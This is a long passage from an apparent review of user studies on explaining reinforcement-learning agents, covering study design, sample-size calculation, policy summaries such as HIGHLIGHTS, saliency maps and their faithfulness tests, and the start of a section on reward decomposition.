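Olson and colleagues combined the two designs. Every participant tried to identify the faulty agent before and after seeing explanations, but each saw only one of two kinds of counterfactual. Order effects can therefore affect the comparison with no explanation, but not the comparison between the two kinds.

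### Recruiting, checking and paying participants

Many researchers recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, or Prolific, a similar service for research studies. Both supply many people quickly, but some click through without reading. In the chess study, 97 people attempted the test puzzles, and 70 remained after Shymanski and colleagues removed attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of errors. They used Prolific for the pension study. Olson and colleagues instead brought 60 people to Oregon State University, where a facilitator explained the unfamiliar images and kept everyone at the same pace. Working in person gives researchers more control but a smaller and more local sample.

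Neither source supplies many developers, so failure among crowdworkers is weak evidence that a debugging tool would fail with the people who need it.

Comprehension quizzes filter out people who have misunderstood the task. Huber and colleagues had participants play Pacman, then pass a quiz on its rules and another on the videos and, where relevant, the saliency maps. Towers and colleagues removed anyone who got both opening questions wrong. They had no later attention checks, but say they would add some. Participants also learn from a quiz, so if only the explanation group takes an extra one, the control group should get something comparable.

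How participants are paid affects how hard they try. In a pilot of the chess study, participants earned a bonus for each test puzzle they solved without an error, and they stopped being careful once they had made a mistake. Shymanski and colleagues then took 20% off a puzzle's bonus for each mistake, so participants still had a reason to get the next move right.

Exclusion rules can bias a comparison if they affect the groups differently. The *GANterfactual-RL* study started with 30 people in each group and excluded, among others, those who never looked at a counterfactual. That rule could not exclude anyone in the control group, which kept all 30 people, while the group with the new counterfactuals shrank to 23 and may have lost its least attentive members. An attention test that people in every group can fail would be fairer.

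Researchers can guard against choosing such rules to suit the results by preregistering the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, measures, exclusions and planned analysis before collecting data. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends this to prevent p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one is significant. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments with language models as participants need it too. Huber and colleagues preregistered their *GANterfactual-RL* study.

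### How many participants

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers usually express this difference as a standardized difference, d, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If d is 0.7 and the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the explanation group scores higher than a random person from the control group 69% of the time. If d is 0.4, this falls to 61%.

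Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

The 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. With d = 0.7, n is 12.37 / 0.49, or 25.2. Estimating the standard deviation from the sample adds about 0.7 of a person, and the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of means, needs about 5% more people. This brings n to 27.1, which rounds up to 28, the number Huber and colleagues planned for each group in the *GANterfactual-RL* study.

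With d = 0.4, n is 12.37 / 0.16 = 77.3, or 82 after the same adjustments. Detecting a difference a little over half as large takes almost three times as many people, because n is inversely proportional to the square of d. A study with 28 people per group would detect a difference of 0.4 only a little over 40% of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence against a modest benefit from the explanation.

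These numbers depend on the study design. In a within-subjects study where each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 15 people in total are enough to detect a difference of 0.7, compared with 56 in two separate groups. A two-by-two study testing whether saliency maps help more with well-chosen clips than with random ones needs about four times as many people in total as a two-group study testing for a simple difference of the same size.

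A one-sided test needs fewer participants than a two-sided one, which would need about 35 per group for d = 0.7, but it can only detect a difference in the predicted direction. Huber and colleagues predicted that an older type of counterfactual would mislead people. The group that saw it instead scored higher than the control group, and the planned test could not detect an improvement.

Researchers also have to allow for exclusions. The *GANterfactual-RL* study lost 23% of one group, and Septon and colleagues lost 23% of participants in their driving study but only 3% in their Pacman study. At a 23% loss, a study would need to recruit 37 people per group to keep 28.

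## Policy summaries: showing people selected behavior

People rarely have time to watch everything an agent does, and much of it is uneventful. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. A policy summary shows a few clips instead, so the rule for selecting them also determines what viewers miss. Most user studies of summaries compare one selection rule with another.

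### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, gives every state the agent passes through an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in that state. A large gap means that a wrong move would cost the agent a lot of future reward. The algorithm runs while the agent plays:

1. At each step, it computes the importance of the current state.
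2. If the summary has fewer than k clips, it adds one for this state. If the summary is full, the new state must be more important than the least important one there, which it then replaces.
3. It includes the states just before and after, so that viewers can see what led to the decision and what came of it.
4. It then ignores the next stretch of play, so that clips do not overlap.

Amir and Amir kept five clips from 50 games. Each clip had 40 states, including ten after the important state, and the algorithm skipped 50 states before checking for another important state.

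Suppose that k is 2 and Pacman meets four situations in this order, far enough apart for the algorithm to consider them all:

| State | Situation | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance | Nearest ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The junction with ten pills on the left | 7.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 5 cells |
| B | A ghost beside Pacman in a corridor | 6 | −8 | 14 | 1 cell |
| C | A ghost beside Pacman at a corner | 7 | −9 | 16 | 1 cell |
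| D | A blue ghost within reach | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4 cells |

The algorithm adds A and B because there is room in the summary, then replaces A, the less important of the two, with C. It leaves out D, which scores lower than both B and C. The viewer sees two encounters with a dangerous ghost and learns nothing about how the agent hunts.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV makes the clips more diverse by comparing each new state only with the most similar one in the summary. Suppose similarity depends on the distance to the nearest ghost. C is most similar to B and replaces it, and D is most similar to A and replaces it. The viewer now sees one dangerous encounter and one hunt. However, the result depends on the order of the states. If Pacman had met B and C first, they would have filled the summary, and D could not have replaced either.

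Amir and Amir acknowledge that their importance score makes less sense when there are many possible actions, because the worst may be one that no agent would consider. Other researchers measure the gap differently. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value from the best, and Septon and colleagues subtracted the second-best. The choice matters when only one move is bad. Compare a state with Q-values of 6, 5.8, 5.5 and −8 with one where they are 6, −8, −8 and −8:

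| Definition of importance | Only one bad move | Only one good move |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 14 | 14 |
| Best minus average | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| Best minus second-best | 0.2 | 14 |

Under Amir and Amir's definition the two states are equally important, although almost any player would survive the one with a single bad move.

### Telling a good Pacman agent from a bad one

For their 2018 experiments, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents using each of three kinds of summary.

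The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips from random moments and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. (If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise that to 78%.) The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir argue that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the best and worst were easy to tell apart even with random clips. The opening clips misled people about the best and worst agents, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

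The second experiment, with 48 participants, replaced the opening clips with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Both versions of the algorithm beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for the diverse one. The diverse version beat the basic one only on the hardest pair of agents. Many participants explained that they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent in that pair.

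People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the second experiment, they made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

These agents differed only in how long they had trained, so the experiments show that people could tell which one played better, but not that they understood how either one played. The agents in Huber and colleagues' two-by-two study had different goals, and chosen clips again worked better than random ones.

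### Critical states and when to take over

Huang and colleagues call a state critical when the best action is much better than the average one. They wanted to help people who supervise a robot or a self-driving car decide when to take control. Their main study used two policies for driving on a simulated highway, trained for 10,000 and 3,000 iterations. The policies crashed at similar rates, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less-trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled.

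The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, sorted them into ten clusters of similar states, and picked the most critical state from each. Sixty participants saw either these states, random states or a minute of continuous driving, then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy, so seeing the critical states made people more willing to rely even on the worse one.

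Huang and colleagues ran a preliminary study with 72 people to test whether viewers notice an agent's faults. They assembled sets of critical states from the game Pong, each with at most one error. People who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it much less than people who saw a correct set. Leaving out a state that the agent should have treated as critical did not significantly reduce trust, perhaps because a missing state is harder to notice. However, each group had only about 12 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about a standard deviation or more.

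### How viewers generalize from examples

After watching a summary, people still have to infer what the agent would do in situations it didn't show. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compares two models of how they do this. In imitation learning, the viewer finds the most similar example and expects the same action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goals and then works out which actions would achieve them. Researchers have also assumed that people reason in this second way when using demonstrations to teach them a robot's goals.

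A viewer who imitates the agent needs examples close to the situations that will come up later, while one who infers the agent's goals needs examples of choices that rule out other goals. In computer simulations, summaries designed for one kind of viewer usually worked badly for the other.

Lage and colleagues then gave 147 people a summary of one of two agents and asked them to predict nine of its actions in new states. One agent chose drugs for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, with the names disguised. The other moved around a grid of colored tiles.

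| | HIV treatment | Colored grid |
|---|---|---|
| Summary designed for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Summary designed for inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants said they looked for similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary designed for imitation worked significantly better. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, and the type of summary made no significant difference. People who inferred a goal correctly predicted 66% of the actions, compared with 27% for those who imitated, but they may have been better at the task to begin with.

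So no single model of the viewer fits every task. When the subject is unfamiliar, it seems best to choose examples that resemble the situations users will face. However, the HIV summary for imitation showed 12 separate states, while the other showed short sequences of three. Neighboring states tend to be alike, so people who saw the sequences may have had fewer distinct cases to match. Even with the better summary, participants got more than half of their predictions wrong.

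### Summaries for a particular question

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, which is inefficient for choosing between two agents. If both Pacman agents flee from a nearby ghost, clips of them fleeing don't help anyone choose. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, instead find and rank states in which the two agents would act differently. In their user study, people chose the better agent more often with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. However, these summaries leave out any fault the agents share.

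Another approach is to let users ask questions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) presents a method that summarizes how a team of agents coordinates its tasks and answers queries about particular behavior. In a study of the summaries alone, 20 people saw both these summaries and simpler ones. They answered questions about coordination better with the new summaries, but rated them significantly higher only for completeness. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), a language model interprets the user's question about a policy, and the researchers test the answers against data on the agent's behavior. This checks whether the answers are accurate, but not whether people know what to ask, and someone who doesn't suspect a fault is unlikely to ask about it.

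*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) presents a method for finding intermediate goals, called strategic states. The method groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then picks the states in each group that lie on many of the routes out. In a maze of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doorways.

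The researchers tested the method with two agents in a small version of Pacman, one that ate food and one that hunted the ghost. Participants answered ten questions with strategic states and ten with a visual display of decision rules, choosing "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear" each time. The researchers received 37 responses and removed five probable duplicates. Accuracy was significantly higher with strategic states (p = 0.01), but some of the difference comes from the "Unclear" option, which could never be correct. Participants chose it for more than 25% of the rule displays and less than 5% of the strategic states. If they had been forced to guess instead, accuracy would have risen by about 12 percentage points with the rules and by no more than two or three with strategic states.

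Luss and colleagues did not compare their method with HIGHLIGHTS in the user study. They argue that a state where the choice of action matters is not necessarily one the agent is aiming for. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show whether people would have recognized the two goals just as well from ordinary clips.

### Summaries written by language models

Viewers have to interpret clips themselves, whereas a written summary includes an interpretation. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based program to caption each observation and action, for example that the agent is facing a locked door and moves forward. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the captions from many episodes and writes several summaries of the agent's habits. The system then selects one that is neither the most generic nor the most unusual.

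In a user study by Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 192 people judged agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see a wide area, one could see only the nearest cells, and one moved at random. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behavior, then rated a written summary of it and a set of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and 75.5% preferred the text. Next, they saw only text or only clips and matched each summary to one of three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. *SySLLM* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports p-values between 0.31 and 0.41 for these comparisons. For the agent that could see only the nearest cells, people who had read the text were more confident than those who had watched the clips (p = 0.0008).

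The order of the tasks may have favored the text. Participants had just watched two minutes of video, so they probably learned little from further clips.

One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at odd corners. But the language model had received only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so it had to infer any reasons it gave from the agent's behavior, as a human viewer would.

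Admoni and colleagues also had six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning write their own summaries from two-minute videos. With partial matches counted as half, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of the model's. Every student who judged one agent rejected the model's claim that it frequently checked for walls. However, students who had watched only two minutes of play couldn't confirm patterns that the model drew from 50 episodes. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, was several generations old by 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be no easier to find. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to tell whether it matches the agent's behavior.

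### Important moments are not typical

HIGHLIGHTS selects moments when a lot is at stake, so its clips are unrepresentative by design. Suppose Pacman has 400 close encounters with ghosts over 50 games, and a ghost catches him in 40 of those encounters. If the summary shows five encounters and he dies in two, viewers see a failure rate of 40% when the real one is 10%. If he escapes in all five, he appears never to get caught. The clips also leave out small, constant weaknesses. An agent that wanders around empty corridors loses points in every game, but no single wrong turn matters enough to be included in the summary.

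*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the HIGHLIGHTS clips as representative of an agent's best performance, which isn't quite right. Importance measures what is at stake, not whether the agent succeeds, and Amir and Amir's participants saw an agent die. But the paper also argues more broadly that summaries should include other kinds of moments, which would help reveal weaknesses that HIGHLIGHTS misses.

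A more serious problem is that the algorithm relies on the agent's own Q-values. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are deadly will value moving toward one almost as highly as moving away. The gap between the two values is then close to zero, so the summary omits the agent's worst mistake. Amir and Amir warn that poor agents may not recognize the states people consider important, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

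They also recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that people don't give a single event too much or too little weight. For the Pacman example, a caption could state that he meets a ghost this close about eight times a game and escapes nine times out of ten.

Random clips show more typical play than selected clips do, yet people chose between agents less well with them. Someone can choose the better agent while badly misjudging how well both agents usually perform. To find out whether a summary distorts expectations, researchers would have to ask people to estimate, for example, how many of the next 100 encounters Pacman will survive, and compare their estimates with what happens.

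## Saliency maps: showing people what the agent responds to

Saliency maps are meant to show what on the screen an agent was responding to, which a clip of Pacman turning right does not show. In user studies, they have helped people find a flaw that researchers had planted but have done little to help people understand an agent's strategy.

### How to compute a map

Most of the maps in these studies come from perturbation, which means hiding part of the image and measuring how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small area around one pixel, so the network can no longer tell exactly where an object is. (A gray square would also hide the object, but it would add edges and a color that were not in the picture.) They do this at every fifth pixel across and down, so an image of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 runs of the network. The score of each spot is

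S = ½ Σ [output(a) − output′(a)]²

where output′ comes from the blurred image and the sum runs over all actions a.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, paint over one whole object at a time in the background color and score it by how much the Q-value of the chosen action drops. A positive score means the object is good for the agent, and a negative score means it is bad.

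Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, wanted maps that highlight only what matters to the chosen action. Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

Here b runs over all actions. Hiding a feature lowers the chosen action's share by Δp. It may also change how the other actions compare with one another. The number K falls from 1 toward 0 as that change grows. The score is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either Δp or K is low.

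At the junction in the earlier example, removing the power pill leaves only the risk of being caught if the agent goes right, worth −2.0. Removing the ghost removes that risk, but also the chance to eat the ghost, which leaves 3.6 for the power pill. Suppose also that the agent uses the score counter to judge how the game is going, and that hiding the counter lowers both Q-values by 2.

| Hidden | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Change over all actions | Drop for chosen action | SARFA |
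|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 7.9 | | | |
| Power pill | 6.5 | −2.0 | 49.0 | 9.9 | 0.89 |
| Ghost | 6.5 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| Row of pills on the left | 0 | 7.9 | 21.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score counter | 4.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

(With two moves there is only one other action, so K is always 1. Hiding the row of pills raises the share of going right, which would make the SARFA score negative, so the table gives it as 0.)

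The three formulas produce different maps of the same decision. Greydanus and colleagues' formula makes the row of pills brighter than the ghost, because the pills matter a lot to the move the agent rejected. Iyer and colleagues' formula leaves the pills dark but highlights the score counter, which has no bearing on whether to go left or right. SARFA highlights only the power pill and the ghost. But the viewer sees one bright ghost and can't tell that it is both a danger and a source of reward.

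Huber and colleagues made the maps for their two-by-two study with layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't change the image. The method starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backward through the network to the pixels, dividing the value at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. Their version follows only the largest contributor through several of the layers, which keeps the highlighted area small.

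### Finding a planted flaw

The most encouraging result comes from Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agents, one of which had learned to copy an expert's moves from hint pixels at the top of the screen. The researchers asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy, first after plain videos and then after the same videos with saliency maps:

| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with maps |
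|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| The agent that used the hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Seven more students gave the correct answer, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many switched in each direction. If seven switched to the correct answer and none switched away, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.016). If ten switched to it and three switched away, the p-value would be 0.09. The totals don't show which happened, and repetition may explain part of the gain.

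The maps' effect on the students' understanding was clearer when they were asked what visual information the hint-using agent mainly relied on. After the plain videos, 21 of the 31 named the ball, but after seeing the maps, 21 named the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, because in some frames the map highlighted both.

Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to diagnose agents that played badly. Their Ms. Pacman agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps showed almost no response to the ghosts. The maps did not reveal why, but they led the researchers to check the rewards, where they found that the agents received no penalty for being caught.

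### Matching maps to play and predicting moves

Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh to test object maps from Ms. Pacman. In a matching task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three frames of an object map and judged whether the frames came from that clip. They did in half of the 20 trials. In the other half, the frames came from a clip in which Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not tell the answer from his location alone.

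Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so reading these maps seems to take practice. Iyer and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.81, which is the chance that a true match scores higher than a false one. The score is the percentage of the 40 participants who answered "match". Pooling answers this way cancels out many individual mistakes, so the 61% is a better guide to how well one person can use a map.

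In the prediction task, participants watched clips that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the object maps of those frames. The map group correctly predicted 58.0% of the moves and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

However, the map group saw the maps instead of the screenshots. The maps left out the walls and didn't make clear what each object was. The loss of this information may have offset any benefit from the shading.

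Results also varied between situations. In one, Pacman could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward some pellets. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% expected him to go for the cherry, as a human player might. The map marked the pellets as important, and 60% of the people who saw it correctly predicted that he would go down. People predicted better with maps in two of the ten situations and with screenshots in one, with p-values of 0.007, 0.025 and 0.027. None of these differences would be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.005. The cherry example suggests that maps could be most useful where the agent's priorities differ from a human player's, but a new study would have to test this.

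### Adding maps to well-chosen clips

Huber and colleagues' study with 133 participants is a better test of what maps add, because people saw the same clips either with or without them. Well-chosen clips raised the scores for picking important objects (p = 0.008 without maps), but the maps made no significant difference on any main measure:

| Measure | Clips | Without maps | With maps | p-value for a gain from maps |
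|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking important objects | Random | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.965 |
| Picking important objects | Chosen | 2.50 | 2.55 | 0.514 |
| Choosing the better agent | Random | 54% | 65% | 0.062 |
| Choosing the better agent | Chosen | 70% | 71% | 0.307 |
| Describing the strategy | Chosen | 1.50 | 2.13 | 0.088 |

Two of the results come close to significance, and Huber and colleagues treat them as leads for future research. The gain in the descriptions resembles a near-significant gain that Anderson and colleagues found with saliency maps in their strategy game. But Huber and colleagues ran nine tests for a benefit from maps, and the four on satisfaction all gave p-values above 0.6. Even if maps had no effect, we would expect about one test in nine to give a p-value below 0.1.

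The tests were one-sided, so the p-value of 0.965 means that the difference went in the opposite direction from the one tested. A test for harm would have given about 0.035, but nobody planned that test, and it is one of many possible comparisons. Still, maps laid over uneventful clips may have distracted people from what little the clips showed.

Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps. In the object and description task, fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did when they chose between agents. One participant wrote that the green area needed to be bigger or more prominent. The highlighting moved as the video played, so viewers had to follow it and the game at once, although they could pause.

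In pilot studies, a few people also misread the maps. They thought an agent with widely spread highlighting was good because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what mattered. People who knew something about machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the main study, participants with a background in AI chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

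### Maps as hints in chess

Puri and colleagues report a much larger benefit. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, which is roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds of map, which highlighted the pieces behind the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
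| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Compared with having no map, players did better with SARFA and worse with either of the older methods. The paper's text contradicts these figures by describing the maps made with Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the tactic. A study that compared SARFA only with the older maps would have greatly exaggerated its benefit.

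However, the study tested how well players solved puzzles, not how well they understood an agent. A map of the pieces behind the right move is a hint, and it can help a player who learns nothing about how Stockfish works. The study also used Stockfish 10, which wasn't an RL agent. It chose moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reached with hand-made rules.

Puri and colleagues also had three experts mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the experts' markings better than the other maps did. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that this measures agreement with human reasoning rather than faithfulness to the agent's. The same objection applies to *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which asked participants to answer yes or no to whether a map was reasonable and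 matched their own understanding. If an agent relies on something no human would look at, an accurate map of it would do badly on both tests.

### Testing claims by changing the game

Researchers interpret saliency maps too, and they rarely check their interpretations. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. Of these claims, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, that evidence was saliency maps from additional games, and for the other two it came from changing the agent's input.

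Some of the claims could not be tested. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would disprove it. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating separately which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behavior results. A researcher can then change the objects in the game and see whether the highlighting and the behavior change as predicted.

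They did this with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers directly set details such as the positions of objects. Using Toybox avoids a weakness of perturbation, which produces images that could never occur in the game. A network's reaction to such images may reveal little about how it normally plays.

The Breakout experiment tested the claim that an agent had learned to aim the ball at tunnels in the brick wall. If it had, the highlighting should follow the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways in steps. The highlighting on the tunnel grew weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. Because the paddle was on the right, the agent might have been responding only to a tunnel within easy reach, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The highlighting pattern still did not carry over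 to the new position. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location, not only on its presence.

The experiment shows that a bright tunnel in one frame is poor evidence of a general strategy. It measured highlighting and not where the ball went, so it does not rule out that the agent sometimes aims at tunnels.

The other two cases come from Amidar, a game similar to Pacman in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. One possible reason was that the agent used the score to keep track of where it was on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

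- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

They ran 50 samples and looked at the first 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, so the score did matter, as the map suggested. But some changes reduced the reward much more than others, while the highlighting on the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was at most 0.274, and it was significant for only one of the four changes. Someone watching the map could not have told whether the agent was coping with the false score or failing because of it.

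In the remaining case, people had the impression that the maps highlighted enemies more strongly the closer they were to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The evidence from 1,000 frames of normal play was weak and inconsistent. One enemy was highlighted more strongly when it was closer (a correlation of −0.275 between distance and highlighting), but another slightly more strongly when it was farther away (0.119). When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, the correlations all fell between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed significantly from zero. The pattern people saw either did not exist or had some other cause.

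Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent, not for explaining it. Greydanus and colleagues' discovery about the ghosts is an example of exploration, because they treated the map as a reason to check the rewards.

### Checking a map against the network

Researchers also test whether the map depends on what the network has learned. They replace the output layer's weights with random numbers, make a new map and compare it with the original. They then randomize the next layer, and so on back to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the original can't reflect the agent's training.

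Huber and colleagues ran this check on the maps from their user study, using 1,000 states from Pacman. The maps did change as more layers became random, so they depended on the learned weights. But they changed too little when only the last layers were random. Those layers turn what the network has detected into a value for each action, so the maps barely distinguish between actions. At the junction, such a map would look much the same for a move to the right as for a move to the left. This may partly explain why the maps helped participants so little.

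Huber, Limmer and André found a similar problem with Greydanus and colleagues' method, whose maps depended little on the output layer. Switching to a formula that counts only the chosen action largely solved the problem. In the junction table, this is the change from the all-actions column to the chosen-action column.

A map can pass this check without being faithful, so Huber, Limmer and André also tested whether the map's brightest pixels had the most influence on the agent. They started with a fully hidden screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those brightest in the map, and recorded how quickly the agent's output for its original action recovered. They compared five methods on four Atari games, and none did well on every version of the test. SARFA was best at finding what favored the chosen action over the others. Methods that simply covered patches of the screen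 were better at finding what made the whole situation good or bad, such as the game score. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score.

The results also depended on whether the test hid the screen with black or with random noise. Methods that made their maps with black patches did well with black but poorly with noise. With noise, random maps sometimes beat all five methods. One good score therefore doesn't establish that a map is faithful. Researchers planning a user study need to decide which question they want to answer with the map and test it on their own agent.

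Researchers still have no definitive record of what a trained agent responds to against which they could check a saliency map. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues could verify only one case, in which they had inserted the feature themselves. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console as a program whose every step is known and to which researchers can apply gradient-based explanation methods. Researchers can now check, for example, a map of how the joystick affects the screen, but not yet a map of an agent that plays the games.

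### Where, but not why or how

The location of the highlights was enough to expose the planted flaw, because the hint pixels had no role in the game. Understanding a strategy requires more information than location, because the highlighted objects are usually ones any sensible player would watch.

A saliency map doesn't show why an object matters to the agent. It can highlight a ghost, for example, without showing whether the agent is hunting it or fleeing from it. Huber and colleagues' three agents had different rewards, but the maps mostly highlighted the area around Pacman for all of them, so they did little to help people tell the goals apart. In Towers and colleagues' 2025 study, people who saw SARFA maps consistently mistook one agent's goal for another.

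A saliency map also does not show how the agent uses what it responds to. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The maps correctly highlighted the ball and both paddles as important, but this wrongly suggested that the agent was aiming the ball past its opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball, although it had easily won the normal game. It had probably learned to locate the ball by watching the opponent's paddle, which tends to move up and down with the ball.

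Dark areas are just as easy to misread. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent responded to little except its own paddle before its winning shot, and hardly at all to the ball. They suggest that the ball moved so predictably that the agent didn't need the ball's position in every frame. The network also had a memory, which a map of the current frame leaves out. And methods that work by removing things can't show that an absence matters. If Pacman takes a corridor because there are no ghosts in it, these methods have no ghost to remove.

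*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how the highlighting changes during training, so researchers can compare numbers instead of interpreting single maps. For people who need to understand one decision, Huber and colleagues suggest showing the clips first, offering a map only on request, and adding text that explains how to read it. That might solve the problems of distraction and unfamiliarity, but the text would also have to explain why and how the agent uses the highlighted information, and its author would need evidence beyond the map.

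## Reward decomposition: showing people which rewards the agent expects

Reward bars show whether Pacman is hunting a ghost or fleeing from it, which saliency maps do not. A ghost the agent expects to eat adds to a positive bar, and a ghost that may catch it adds to a negative one. In user studies, people who saw the bars were better at identifying an agent's goals, but not reliably better at predicting its next move.

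### Splitting the Q-value

The total Q-value is the sum of one Q-value for each named type of reward, c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, which controls a tank, had six types of reward. Suppose it is choosing between a large enemy fort and a small one, with these invented values:

| Type of reward | Large fort | Small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
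| Enemy forts damaged | 85 | 55 | +30 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 110 | 135 | −25 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −28 | −40 | +12 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −10 | −13 | +3 |
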